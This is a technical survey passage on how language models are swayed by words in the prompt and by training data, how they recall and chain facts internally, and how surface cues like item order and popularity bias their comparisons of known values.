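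Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are largely specific to a relation, because the search for each relation selected a different set. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found much more sharing when they studied 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran one search on a mixture of all the relations and kept the top 80 heads, 75 of which also appeared in the top 80 for at least one individual relation. On average, the mixed set shared 33 heads with the set for a single relation, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Turning off the mixed set worked about as well as turning off the set chosen for the relation being tested. But a set chosen for one relation worked better on that relation than on others, so some of the heads seem to be specialised.

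### Larger models

Larger models are less prone to some of these effects and more prone to others. Liu and Chu found that the tendency to repeat a sentence from the prompt generally weakened with size. In the Qwen3 family, the increase in log-probability per token for a stated opinion fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. The exception was false statements about the question's subject, whose pull grew slightly with size. Sentences merely related in topic to the context also gained more in larger models.

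Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the effect of single words in the prompt on an older family of models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A random word in the prompt raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. For a word supplied by a false statement, the increase fell with model size, from 9.69 to 2.30. The false-statement result conflicts with Liu and Chu's, perhaps because the models were older or because repeating a whole sentence is a different task from producing one word.

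Semantic leakage seems to increase with model size, at least among small models. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found less leakage in the smaller ones overall, although some medium-sized models leaked more than larger ones. Smaller models may leak less because they have learned fewer associations.

### Priming through training

New training text can have a similar effect, even when it is not in the prompt. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on odd passages, including one in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, when asked about the colour of polluted water, a model answered that it is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also started to describe sand and human skin as vermilion.

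The researchers repeated this with 1,320 passages, training on each one separately. The passages contained 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. For a keyword $k$ and a set of unrelated prompts $x_j$ on the same theme, they defined the priming score as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid x_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid x_j)}$$

A score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as likely on average. The score doesn't show how often the model will say the word, since a very unlikely word can become ten times as likely and still be rare.

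The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was before training. If the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in the new passage, training usually caused priming. Otherwise, training caused little. This pattern held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama) and appeared after just three presentations of a passage. When the researchers put the passages in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

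A keyword's surprise seems to be a cause of priming, not just a sign of it. The researchers rewrote 48 of the passages that caused the most priming, adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. This cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in the other two model families, while the models still learned the original passage. The researchers also tried discarding the largest 8% of the changes training made to the model's parameters. In PaLM 2, this reduced the median score by 96% and left memory of the passage largely intact, but they don't know why it works.

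### Effects on questions with a right answer

Gonen and colleagues accept that leakage is not necessarily good or bad. When they asked GPT-4o for a story about a child named Coral, it wrote about the seaside, which many readers would probably enjoy. Leakage may also seem harmless with the prompt "He works as a", because it has no correct completion and driving a school bus is a good job.

Even open-ended writing can have requirements that leakage violates. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. The word never appeared, but it often affected the subject and imagery. A model whose word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument with amber wood. When a second copy of the model was asked which of two stories went with a given word, it chose correctly 78% of the time for Claude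 Opus 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4, where guessing would give 50%. Short jokes didn't leak the word, apparently because models tend to tell the same few jokes whatever the word is. The gender questions also have a suitable answer, which is that walking past a cosmetics store isn't useful evidence of a person's gender.

Among these studies, Liu and Chu give the clearest evidence that words in the prompt can make a model get facts wrong. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 74.1% to 55.9% when the question followed a true statement about a different subject, and to 46.5% when it followed a false statement about the same subject. The true statements are the better test of priming, because a model that repeats a false statement may be trusting the prompt. True statements mostly hurt the base models, whose average fell from 67.9% to 35.6%, while the versions trained to follow instructions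 fell only from 80.3% to 76.2%. Some of the errors may have little to do with the content of the added text, since one of these models dropped from 80.8% to 53.2% when that text was its own earlier answer.

When a wrong answer becomes more likely, the model's choice often stays the same. In the capital-city test by Niu and colleagues, the distracting context cut the correct answer's lead over the distracting word by about 3 in log-odds, to 7.69, which still left the correct answer roughly 2,200 times as likely. If the lead had started at only 1, the same shift would have reversed the model's choice. Entrainment should therefore do the most harm where the model is already unsure. Zheng and Shi also measured the correct answer's lead rather than accuracy, so their results don't show how many answers changed.

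These tests mostly involve words already in the prompt, whereas "school bus" is only associated with "yellow". Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, tested associations on questions with a right answer. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories and tend to be slower when the pairs go against a stereotype. Given a word like "salary", a model might have to choose between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family" in one condition, and between "Female + Career" and "Male + Family" in the other. The correct choice contains "Career" in both conditions, so the second is a conflict item, where the correct answer goes against the stereotype.

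A model might also refuse to answer a question about gender, which could look like an error caused by the stereotype. The researchers therefore estimated how often each model gave a valid answer, and then compared accuracy among the valid answers alone:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pairs fit the stereotype}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pairs conflict with it})$$

Nearly all the answers were valid. On the questions about careers and family, conflicting pairs lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of 2.6 to 17.3. The drop was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, and the interval for GPT-5 included zero. All three models showed smaller effects on questions about science and the arts. With only 80 questions per condition, the test could have missed a small effect in GPT-5, but a drop as large as the one in Claude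 Sonnet 4 is unlikely.

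## Recalling facts directly or through an intermediate step

A language model can complete "Dallas is in the state of" with "Texas" because it learned that fact in training. Researchers worked out the main stages of this kind of recall in 2023, using models that are now old. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described three:

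1. In the early layers, MLPs at the subject's last token add information about the subject. The vector for "Dallas" comes to hold many facts about the city, such as its state, its country and perhaps its football team. This stage is subject enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is in the state of") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token extract the attribute that fits the relation, here "Texas", from the enriched vector.

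To test the first stage, the researchers replaced the enriched subject vectors with versions from earlier layers, and successful extractions fell by up to 50%. They also tested whether the heads in the third stage merely pass on whatever the subject is most strongly associated with. When a head extracted the right attribute, it moved that attribute to first place from an average rank of about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's vector favoured. Enrichment resembles priming because it adds facts about Dallas whether or not they are relevant, but extraction depends on the question.

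The answer can come from the sum of several signals, as Chughtai and colleagues found with the Colosseum. Suppose the heads that respond to "Dallas" add 3 to the logits of both "Texas" and "Cowboys", while those that respond to "state of" add 2 to both "Texas" and "Ohio". "Texas" then wins with 5, although each group raises another answer just as much.

Adding up signals in this way can also produce errors, because the model may choose a word that is strongly linked to the subject even if it doesn't fit the relation well. For example, a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" and "Canada" appear together so often. In 2023, Kang and Choi called this co-occurrence bias and found that it persisted in larger models and after further training. They also found that models did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together. This is weaker evidence of bias,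 because models have fewer chances to learn such facts.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

"The capital of the state containing Dallas" requires two facts:

$$\text{capital}(\text{state}(\text{Dallas})) = \text{capital}(\text{Texas}) = \text{Austin}$$

Texas is the bridge entity, the intermediate item that the question doesn't name. A model could also go directly from Dallas to Austin without recalling Texas, since many texts mention both cities.

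Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features.

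The researchers then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, recorded which features represented California, and used them to replace the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for places other than US states could also change the answer, though some had to be activated more strongly.

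A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento", so the swap is good evidence that the model looks up the capital of whichever state it has represented. The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through Texas. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, and a change that large could override the direct path even if the model usually relies heavily on it. The example was also chosen from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

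*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar circuit in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. They traced individual MLP neurons instead of training a replacement model, so their circuit has no error nodes. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large influence on the output. The researchers picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

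They also adjusted one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. For most of them, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model had already found the state and that the neuron helped with the second step. However, the match between the two studies is less independent than it looks, because the researchers knew which groups to look for. Some labels are also imprecise, since one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

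An intermediate variable can also affect decisions that go beyond looking up facts. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model chose visual disturbances, and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were active and promoted both answers.

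Weaker features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. So the unstated diagnosis did influence the choice of question. The experiment shows less about how the model reached the diagnosis. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. That could reflect sensible medical reasoning or just a strong association between pregnancy and preeclampsia. In another case, the model recommended asking about chest pain partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome, but the patient's listed symptoms had barely activated those features.

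### Removing the direct route

Tracing circuits one question at a time can't show how often models take the intermediate step. A larger test has to exclude questions that a model could answer without that step. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to recall the year, 1984, first, but it could answer "the United States" simply because Johansson is from there.

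In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) present SOCRATES, a set of questions designed to prevent this. They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed cases where the model might have guessed the answer or found it through a partial match, as when a university's name contains the name of its city. Most companies keep their training data secret, so a test like this can make direct associations unlikely but can't rule them out.

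The researchers then measured latent composability, which is roughly the share of questions a model answers correctly without written reasoning, among those for which it knows both facts. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. They also formed an internal representation of the bridge more often on question types with high composability, as one would expect if they were using it. Composability may be higher for countries because a country has many closely related facts attached to it, whereas a year is connected to thousands of unrelated events.

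Earlier tests overstated how well models combine facts because they included questions that models could answer through shortcuts. Pan and colleagues report that removing these questions cuts performance by nearly a factor of three, and that models often skip the intermediate step entirely when a question allows a shortcut. The shortcuts may not account for the whole drop. Entities that appear together in training tend to be well known, so removing questions about them also removes some of the facts that models use most easily.

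Another solution is to connect facts that nobody would normally connect. Greenblatt (2026) did this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each type of question had many possible answers, so always giving the most likely one would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, Greenblatt added filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300:

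| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 9.7% on two-step questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The filler contains no useful information and adds no layers, but it gives the model extra token positions at which to process the question.

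Few of the failures come from missing knowledge, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly and scored 96.8% on the full set when it could write out its reasoning. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. He counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

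These results are strong evidence that models can combine facts in their activations, since a direct association between Tesla and radon is very unlikely. Many of the questions have a number or a year as an intermediate step, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The 5% that Yang and colleagues found for years therefore probably reflects a weakness of the models they tested, not a fixed limit, although the two sets of questions are too different to compare directly.

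The steep drop with each added step fits results from small models trained from scratch. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data such models need grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of layers they need grows linearly.

### Answers that appear too early

If a model works through a chain one step at a time, each intermediate answer should appear in its activations before the next one. Several older studies of two-step questions found this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains, using questions with two to four steps that the models had answered correctly and for which they could recall every fact involved. The researchers copied the activation vector from one token and layer into a separate prompt, written to make the model describe what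 the vector represented, and checked whether the description mentioned an intermediate answer or the final one.

On two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in Llama 3 8B, as expected. The bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average (at the subject's last token), and the answer at layer 10.1 (at the last token of the question). On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before even the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, a pattern called layer-order inversion. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, the answer to four-step questions still appeared after the first bridge entity, at layer 9.5 rather than 5.4.

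Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the whole question can prompt a likely answer before the model has worked through the steps, a bit like human intuition. For example, a long question that ends by asking for a country's official language might make "English" likely before the model has identified the country.

An early answer could be present without having much effect. To measure its influence, the researchers corrupted the activations at one position and layer at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell:

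$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{normal}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, the last few tokens mattered much less than the subject. The early answer therefore seems to have had the least influence in Llama 3, where the order was most clearly reversed, which weakens the case against step-by-step computation in that model.

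The method for reading activations is also noisy in early layers, although the reversal in Llama 3 remained after the researchers filtered the descriptions in two ways. This doesn't undermine the Dallas result, because two-step questions showed no reversal. But it does mean a correct answer to a four-step question is weak evidence that the model carried out four steps in order.

### Knowing both facts but failing to combine them

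Models often answer multi-step questions incorrectly even when they can recall every fact required. In the same study, Llama 3 8B could recall both facts for 1,029 two-step questions but got 420 of them (41%) wrong. It failed on 59% of three-step and four-step questions.

A much larger model did worse on a stricter test. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 10,059 two-step English questions for which it could recall both facts. It answered 3,538 (35%) correctly. They had already removed any question the model could answer without the first entity or the first relation, which probably eliminated many of the easier ones.

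The researchers then looked for attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the place where the model produces its answer. They found one group that worked across five languages and other groups that were mostly specific to a single language. Ablating the shared group lowered the log-probability of the correct answer 39 to 89 times as much as ablating random heads did. When a model had answered a question correctly in English but not in another language, amplifying the shared heads corrected up to 51.7% of the errors. In the corrected cases, the model had the knowledge it needed, but the bridge entity had too little influence on the answer.

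Facts that a model learns through fine-tuning (further training on new text) are especially hard for it to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model will say "Japan" when asked for her country, but when asked for that country's head of state, it often names the leader of her old country or just answers "Japan". In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested for this failure in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions that depended on them. With their original facts, they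 had answered 51–54% of the same questions correctly.

Shi's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to output the word "Japan" without changing what it represents in the middle layers, where the second step looks for a country. To check this, Shi compared the activations at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" with the model's normal activations for Japan:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{her country}} - h_{\text{Japan}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{Japan}} \rVert^2}$$

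In Qwen2.5-7B, the representation at layer 24 was slightly further from the new country after fine-tuning (median distance 0.79) than before it (0.70). Replacing this representation with the model's own representation of the new country raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% on questions phrased as sentences to complete, so the second step was working properly but had received the wrong input.

Shi also trained the models to bring the two representations closer together. This reduced the distance to 0.16 and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the two-step questions to 71%, compared with 54% for its original facts. In models trained in a similar way, putting the old country back reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. The interventions worked in both directions and on many questions, so they support the two-step account more strongly than a single example such as Dallas.

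Some failures have a different cause. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The training data also included two-step questions built from 95% of these facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the 95%, even when the first did not. Accuracy stayed near chance if the second fact came from the 5%, although the models could reliably recall that fact on its own.

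Whether the models can combine two facts seems to depend on which layers store those facts. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers turn it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to supply the second fact, which they do not store. A model can therefore combine some pairs of facts by a real two-step computation and fail on others that look just like them.

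Running the same layers twice largely fixed the problem, because the second pass could use facts stored in the lower layers. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and 84% when both were. On questions in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%. Written reasoning gets around the problem in a similar way, because a model that has written down the bridge entity can process that word from the first layer onwards.

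## Choosing between two things whose values the model knows

Comparing the lengths of two rivers also combines facts, because a model has to recall both lengths and then pick the larger. Lehmann and colleagues tested how well models make such comparisons when they can also state each value separately. The study covered ten attributes, including river length, mountain height, city population, stadium capacity, atomic number and the hotness of chilli peppers. Most attributes had about 1,000 well-known items. The researchers paired each item with one random partner from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half, which gave a mix of close and easy comparisons.

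Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the item with the higher value and three for the one with the lower value, and each wording came with the items in both orders. The researchers also asked for each item's value separately, using three wordings, and kept the answer the model gave most confidently.

They then calculated three scores. If $c$ is the correct item, $\hat{c}$ the item the model chooses, and $\hat{n}$ the item that the model's own stated values imply, then

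$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = P(\hat{c} = c), \quad \text{numerical accuracy} = P(\hat{n} = c), \quad \text{internal consistency} = P(\hat{c} = \hat{n})$$

Suppose a model gives the length of the Mystic River as 100 km and that of the Bega River as 240 km, but picks the Mystic as longer. These values rank the rivers correctly, so the pair counts towards numerical accuracy. The model's choice is wrong and also contradicts its values, so the pair lowers the other two scores.

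In all ten models, numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, were barely better than chance at pairwise comparisons. Larger models did better, but not always because their numerical accuracy was higher. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much bigger models but did poorly on the comparisons.

Some details of the method make the stated values look more accurate. The researchers used only the most confident of three answers, and if an answer contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth. They did nothing comparable when measuring pairwise accuracy.

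A model that can state a value when asked may not have that value available when it makes a comparison. It might fail to recall and compare two values in one forward pass for the same reasons that models fail to combine facts in two-step questions. Low internal consistency therefore shows that models don't reliably use what they know, but it doesn't show that they relied on a shortcut.

### Which cues affect the choice

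Because cues such as fame often point to the correct answer, the researchers built a balanced subset of the questions to separate the effect of these cues from that of knowledge. They recorded four yes-or-no features for each question:

- whether the larger item is the more famous one
- whether it comes first in the prompt
- whether its name is more strongly associated with words like "longest"
- whether the model's own stated values rank the pair correctly

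These features have 16 possible combinations. For each wording, the researchers counted the questions with the rarest combination and sampled the same number from each of the others. In the resulting subset, each feature is true half the time, regardless of the other three.

They measured the effect of a feature $F$ with the risk ratio, which divides accuracy when the feature is true by accuracy when it is false:

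$$RR_F = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ true})}{P(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ false})}$$

For order, the ratio is the larger number divided by the smaller, so it measures how strong the preference is whether a model favours the first item or the second.

| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | The strongest cue in every model, almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
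| Association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own values | Around 1.5 in the largest models, lower in small ones |

A ratio of 2 could mean that a model is right 66% of the time when the correct item is in its preferred position and 33% of the time otherwise. The ratio for the model's own values was only 1.5. A model that always followed its stated values would get every question right when those values rank the pair correctly and every question wrong when they don't, so its ratio would be infinite. Even the largest models were far from doing this, although errors in the stated values also push the ratio towards 1.

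The evidence is strongest for order, because the researchers could swap the items without changing anything else. Popularity and association belong to the items themselves, so some unmeasured property might explain part of their effect. Page views are also an imperfect guide to how often a name appeared in a model's training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* reports a rank correlation of 0.76 between page views and mentions in the training data of the OLMo models, which is public. But that sample combined very common and very rare names, and the correlation was 0.41 among the common names alone and 0.10 among the rare ones. Lehmann and colleagues used mostly well-known items, so their popularity ratios may understate the effect of familiarity.

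### Predicting choices without any values

The researchers also fitted a surrogate model that predicts each choice from surface cues alone. It is a logistic regression, which can be written as

$$P(\text{model picks the first item}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 f + w_2 a)}}$$

where $f$ records whether the first item is the more famous one, $a$ records whether it has the stronger association, and $b$ captures any general preference for the first or second position. On questions held out of the fitting, the regression predicted 59% of the choices of Llama3-1B, 70% of those of OLMo2-7B and 65% of those of the two 32-billion-parameter models. For the smallest models, it predicted choices better than the models' own stated values did. For larger models, the stated values were the better predictor.

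Comparing the two predictions for each question gives four cases. Suppose a model correctly states the lengths of the Mystic and the Bega, and the regression predicts that it will pick whichever river comes second. The stated lengths always point to the Bega as the longer river.

| Order in the question | Regression predicts | Model picks | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bega or Mystic | Mystic | Bega | 1: agrees only with its values |
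| Mystic or Bega | Bega | Bega | 2: agrees with both |
| Bega or Mystic | Mystic | Mystic | 3: agrees only with the cues |
| Mystic or Bega | Bega | Mystic | 4: agrees with neither |

Case 3 was more common than Case 1 in the smallest models and less common in the largest. Answers in Case 1 were usually right, while those in Case 3 were much less accurate. Case 4 was rare in most models, which Lehmann and colleagues take as a sign that other cues and random behaviour play little part. But random answers would often fall into the first three cases too. If the values and the regression agree on half of the questions, a coin flip will match at least one of them 75% of the time.

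Case 2 is ambiguous, so the researchers asked those questions again with the items swapped. In larger models such as OLMo2-32B, about 30% of the answers moved to Case 1, because the model kept its choice when the regression predicted it would switch. About half stayed in Case 2. In many small and medium-sized models, a larger share moved to Case 3, so the order of the items had probably determined the original answer.

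### When larger models use their values

To find out when models follow their values, Lehmann and colleagues compared the questions in Case 1 with those in Case 3. They used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{Case 1}} - \mu_{\text{Case 3}}}{\sigma}$$

For the gap between the two stated values (on a log scale), $d$ rose from about 0.04 in models with 1 billion parameters to 0.79 in those with 32 billion. Large models therefore tended to follow their stated values when these were far apart, which is when a rough estimate is enough. They tended to follow the cues when the values were inaccurate or varied with the wording of the question. The smallest models showed little of this pattern.

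Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at choosing between two strategies. But a model that always used the same weighted sum of cues could produce the same pattern. Suppose that fame and position together add 1 to the log-odds of the wrong river, and that the difference in length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the right one for a close pair and 3 for a very unequal pair. The model would then favour the wrong river in the close pair and the right one in the unequal pair, although it applies the same rule to both. The link with inaccurate values may also have another explanation. If a stated value is a poor measure of what the model has stored, the model's choices will contradict it more often, whatever rule the model uses.

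Written reasoning made models rely more on the values they knew. When three Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their pairwise accuracy and internal consistency both rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. In the balanced subset, the three surface cues had almost no effect on the two larger models, but order still had a strong effect on the smallest.

Internal consistency stayed well below 100%, partly because models sometimes recalled different values while reasoning. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the Breg's length as 120 km and the Krka's as 76 km. (The true lengths are 49 km and 73 km.) When it reasoned about which river was shorter, it put the Krka at about 70 km and the Breg at perhaps 30 km, and correctly chose the Breg. The study counts this as inconsistent, although the choice fits the figures written during reasoning. But the model wrote that the Krka was "a bit longer" before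 giving either figure, so the figures may not have determined the answer.

### How the preferences develop during training

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied similar questions in OLMo-2 models saved at different points in training. They counted how often each name had appeared in the training data up to each point. In the full data, for example, France is mentioned about three times as often as Brazil, although Brazil is about 15 times larger.

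At each point, they fitted a regression to the model's choices using the ratio of mentions, the position of the items and the ratio of their true values. They then removed one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The models first favoured the more frequently mentioned country, then whichever country was in a particular position. For the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters, position remained the best predictor. True area became the best predictor after about 1 trillion tokens of training for the 13-billion-parameter model and 400 billion for the 32-billion one.

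By the end of the main stage of training, the largest model chose the bigger country in both orders for 78% of pairs and the smaller one in both orders for 9%. For the other 13%, its answer depended on the order. When it compared universities by number of students, its answer still depended on the order for 37% of pairs. A model can therefore use values to compare one attribute but still rely heavily on position for another.

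These results are correlational, so Chan and colleagues also trained small models from scratch and varied the data. When they chose texts that mention every country about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is good evidence that uneven mentions cause the early preference, although changing the texts also changed their topics. The models learned the task only if the data included enough example comparisons. In one run, they withheld 20% of the country pairs from those examples. Area came to predict the model's choices about as well on the withheld pairs as on the others, so the model had not just memorized the comparisons.

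### Values as directions in the activations

If a model compares stored values, its activations should contain something that works like a value. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for this by asking models for birth years, populations and other numbers. They recorded the activation vector $h$ at the item's name and applied partial least squares, a type of regression that finds a few directions along which the activations vary together with the model's answer. Apart from a constant, its estimate of the answer is

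$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \,(w_k \cdot h)$$

where each $w_k$ is a direction and $c_k$ is its weight. Together, the directions define a linear subspace, a small part of the full space of possible activations. In Llama 2 13B, whose vectors contain 5,120 numbers, seven directions predicted the stated birth year with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Elevation was the hardest of the six attributes to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.43.

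They then steered the model along single directions. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, but as they pushed the activations further along one "birth year" direction, the model gave his birth year as 1929, then 1957 and eventually 2012. Population was harder to control. The stated population of Zittau, a German town, jumped from 40,000 into the billions, reaching 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world.

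Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models use these directions to compare two items. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They used only people whose birth years Llama 3 8B had stated correctly. Even so, the model answered 50% to 76% of the comparisons correctly, depending on which of ten wordings they used.

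Five directions in the model's activations during a comparison were enough to predict the birth years with an $R^2$ above 0.8. Adding the main direction at the end of the second name changed the model's answer much more often than adding a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, adding the main direction had little more effect than adding a random one, and the model's best accuracy on those comparisons was only 56%.

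These findings fit the behavioural results quite well. The activations contain the values during the comparison, and changing them can affect the answer, but the model still often gets the answer wrong. The study doesn't show why, because the researchers fitted the directions using comparisons that the model had answered correctly. They also counted every changed answer, without checking whether a later birth year made the model treat the person as younger. A stricter test would move one birth year gradually and check whether the answer changes when that year passes the other.

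The directions are also not very specific. Steering Llama 2 13B along the birth-year direction also changed the death years it stated, which is partly reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) found that such links can be stronger in a model than in reality. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions fitted to the area of places also predicted their populations, even after the researchers accounted for the real relationship between area and population. A model asked which of two places has the larger area might therefore compare something closer to general size. This heuristic would fail on a large but thinly populated place.

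Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the chosen direction may be the wrong one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without a penalty on complexity tend to pick out features that don't steer the model as expected. It tests this on birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction that does affect the answer.

### Popularity in newer models

Lehmann and colleagues tested models that are small by late-2026 standards. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested some stronger ones in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, but with multiple-choice questions about facts rather than comparisons of values. They kept each question and its correct answer the same and changed how famous the three wrong options were. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 67.3% when the wrong options were all less famous than the correct answer and 58.7% when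 they were all more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.6% and 55.4% in the same two conditions.

Two much smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored about the same in both conditions. The researchers suggest that very famous options can be easier to rule out when they have little to do with the question, which might hide an effect of popularity. Training a model to reason before answering doesn't seem to remove the effect. When very famous wrong options replaced randomly chosen ones, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini lost 5.6 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 7.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

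## Adding numbers and comparing measured quantities

A model that compares the lengths of two rivers has to recall them first, so a wrong answer could come from the recall or the comparison. Arithmetic problems and questions about measured quantities state the numbers in the prompt, which lets researchers see more clearly how a model combines them.

### Choosing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which a war "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and recorded the probabilities of the next two digits. Any number above 32 makes sense. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the impossible endings from that of the possible ones:

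$$\text{score} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

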